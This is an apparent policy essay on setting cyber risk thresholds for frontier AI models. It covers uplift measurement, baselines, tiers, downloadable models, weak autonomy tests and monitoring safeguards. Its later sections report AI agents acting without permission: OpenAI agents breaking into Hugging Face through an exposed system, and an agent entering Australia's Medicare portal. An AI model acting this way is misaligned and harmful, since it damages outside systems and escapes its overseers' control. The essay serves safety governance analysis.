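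Many of the inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the dollar figures are weak evidence. But the calculation shows that before a company could say vetting was enough, it would have to measure how often impostors pass its checks, how often criminals take over approved accounts, and how often users get around the monitoring.

Defenders' needs aren't a reason to draw the line at autonomy in particular. A model that finds and exploits flaws unaided would be especially useful to a hospital with one security employee, and a ban at full autonomy would deny the hospital that model. A line drawn at any useful ability keeps that ability from defenders, and a higher line delays the loss.

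### Putting a number on uplift

Most companies that use uplift as a threshold haven't said how much uplift would cross it, so they can decide after seeing the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Amazon 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers, because the company proposes trials to measure "material uplift" but never says what result would count as material.

Magic's tenfold rule shows that a company can choose a number, although the choice is partly arbitrary. Even with a number, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed the line. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, AI raised the success rate for reaching the internal networks by 50 percentage points, with a plausible range of 24 to 76. The AI clearly crossed a line set at 20 points, but the trial couldn't settle whether it crossed one set at 40. The rule would need to specify whether an uncertain result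 counts as a crossing.

The baseline matters as much as the threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that comparing each model with earlier AI can gradually make a dangerous level of help seem normal. Suppose every new model makes attackers 1.5 times as productive as the one before. None would cross a line set at a twofold gain over its predecessor, but after five models, attackers would be 7.6 times as productive as at the start. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, avoids this problem.

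Testers have to decide what counts as human intervention and which targets count as hardened even for an autonomy line, which looks easier to measure. Simulated networks give a clear result only because testers have already made those choices.

### Waiting for trials

Results from trials with people soon go out of date, in biology as well as hacking. CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 didn't significantly help people complete a series of biological tasks. That result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

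However, evidence that a model is safe goes out of date faster than evidence that it is dangerous. If a trial shows that a model greatly helps skilled attackers, a more capable successor with similar safeguards will probably help them at least as much. Developers could therefore add safeguards based on quick tests of single skills, then relax them if a trial finds little uplift. OpenAI already acts before it has conclusive evidence.

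This approach would sometimes restrict harmless models for months, and a company with commercial rivals might resist it. But waiting for the trial would leave attackers with an unrestricted model during those months. Which mistake is worse depends on the safeguard, since a few months of extra monitoring is a much smaller burden than a halt to development.

### When every model crosses the line

A low line can become less useful if every new model crosses it. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Once a company treats all its new models as High, customers and governments can no longer use the rating to identify which ones need more attention.

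The 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* proposed a "yellow line" for uplift, based on a set of hacking exercises called CyBench, and a separate red line for models able to cause real destruction through cyberattacks. By July 2026, the best models solved about 93% of those exercises, so Anterola and colleagues rejected the test as too easy. Every leading model would now trigger the yellow-line warning.

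But a rule can be useful even if it applies to every model. If every model can help attackers past a bottleneck, every model may need monitoring. The main difficulty is deciding what to do when abilities next increase. Tiers address this by keeping the basic safeguards and adding stricter ones at higher levels. OpenAI's levels follow this pattern, with High described as making existing routes to severe harm worse and Critical as possibly creating new ones.

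More tiers also mean more boundaries to argue about. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes Google's new lower tier but criticises its definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There, the two tiers differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google doesn't explain the difference. A lower cyber tier defined the same way would do little to settle disputes over partial help.

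### Models that anyone can download

Restrictions on a company's model matter less once criminals can download one that is just as good. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts Chinese AI seven to eight months behind the American frontier. AISI estimated in July that downloadable models were four to seven months behind on hacking.

A line on company models can therefore only delay when people get an ability, but the delay is valuable. At the pace Verizon recorded, a typical organisation could complete two rounds of repairs in four months. To use that time well, defenders need early access to the restricted models, or at least to the flaws those models find. Once a comparable model is available to download, strict limits mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules, and developers have a good case for relaxing them.

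Anterola and colleagues also argue that the limit on a model's abilities should depend on how the developer releases it. A model that is acceptable for vetted users could be unacceptable as a download, because nobody can withdraw a download or stop its users from removing the safeguards. Under that approach, developers of downloadable models would need stricter rules at a lower level of ability. An American or European law of this kind would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer, but a law that drew the line at full autonomy would be equally hard to enforce.

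### What an autonomy test can miss

A model can fail an autonomy test because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. On The Last Ones, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. Testers can reduce this problem with larger budgets and expert help, but they can't be sure they have matched every attacker.

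Failure is even less reassuring when a model has had only a few attempts. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5% for models that failed all ten of their attempts. Ten failures don't justify a figure that low, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from zero to about 31%. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attacks would still fail ten in a row about 6% of the time.

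A single missing skill can also hide a great deal of ability, and sometimes a model gets around the gap by luck. Axios reports that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left a system open for anyone on the internet to run code on. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used it as a base. A test with no such opening might have stopped them and made them look less dangerous than they were.

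The warning time can also be very short. Axios reported that OpenAI's score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI's models later improved even more abruptly on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network.

IAPS recommends that US intelligence agencies develop warning signs for models approaching dangerous thresholds. Developers could do the same and keep their red line at full autonomy. But warning signs help only if someone acts on them. If early signs trigger safeguards, the developer has in effect added a lower threshold, and it no longer disagrees with its critics about much.

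### Misuse by people and unauthorised action by models

OpenAI uses the same cyber levels for two dangers: people misusing a model and models acting without permission. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objected that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues something its operators didn't intend. Under that arrangement, a model that was poor at hacking might not trigger those safeguards even if it was likely to disobey in other ways.

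There is a case for using the same line for criminal misuse and for harm an agent causes on its own initiative. Both can involve the ability to find and exploit flaws, so a test of that ability is relevant to both. Criminals may also learn from accidents what is possible. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warns that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents.

People who misuse a model can supply whatever it lacks, but nobody helps a model that acts without permission, so its ability to work alone matters much more in that case. OpenAI's tests of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with tempting targets showed that a model's inclinations matter too.

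Developers can usually leave refusals and vetting until release, but they have to put isolation and monitoring in place before the first test, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

OpenAI has begun to require safeguards that don't depend on a Critical rating. In August 2026, it said it required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It had rated Sol only High. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

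Separate lines for misuse and unauthorised action would fit these differences better. For misuse, a developer could check before release whether the model helps people past a bottleneck. For unauthorised action, it could check before the first test with tools whether the model, or a group of copies working together, could break out and attack something. An autonomy line suits unauthorised action, but OpenAI's Critical level is too high for this purpose. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal had no Critical rating, and an agent can do accidental damage without defeating a hardened target.
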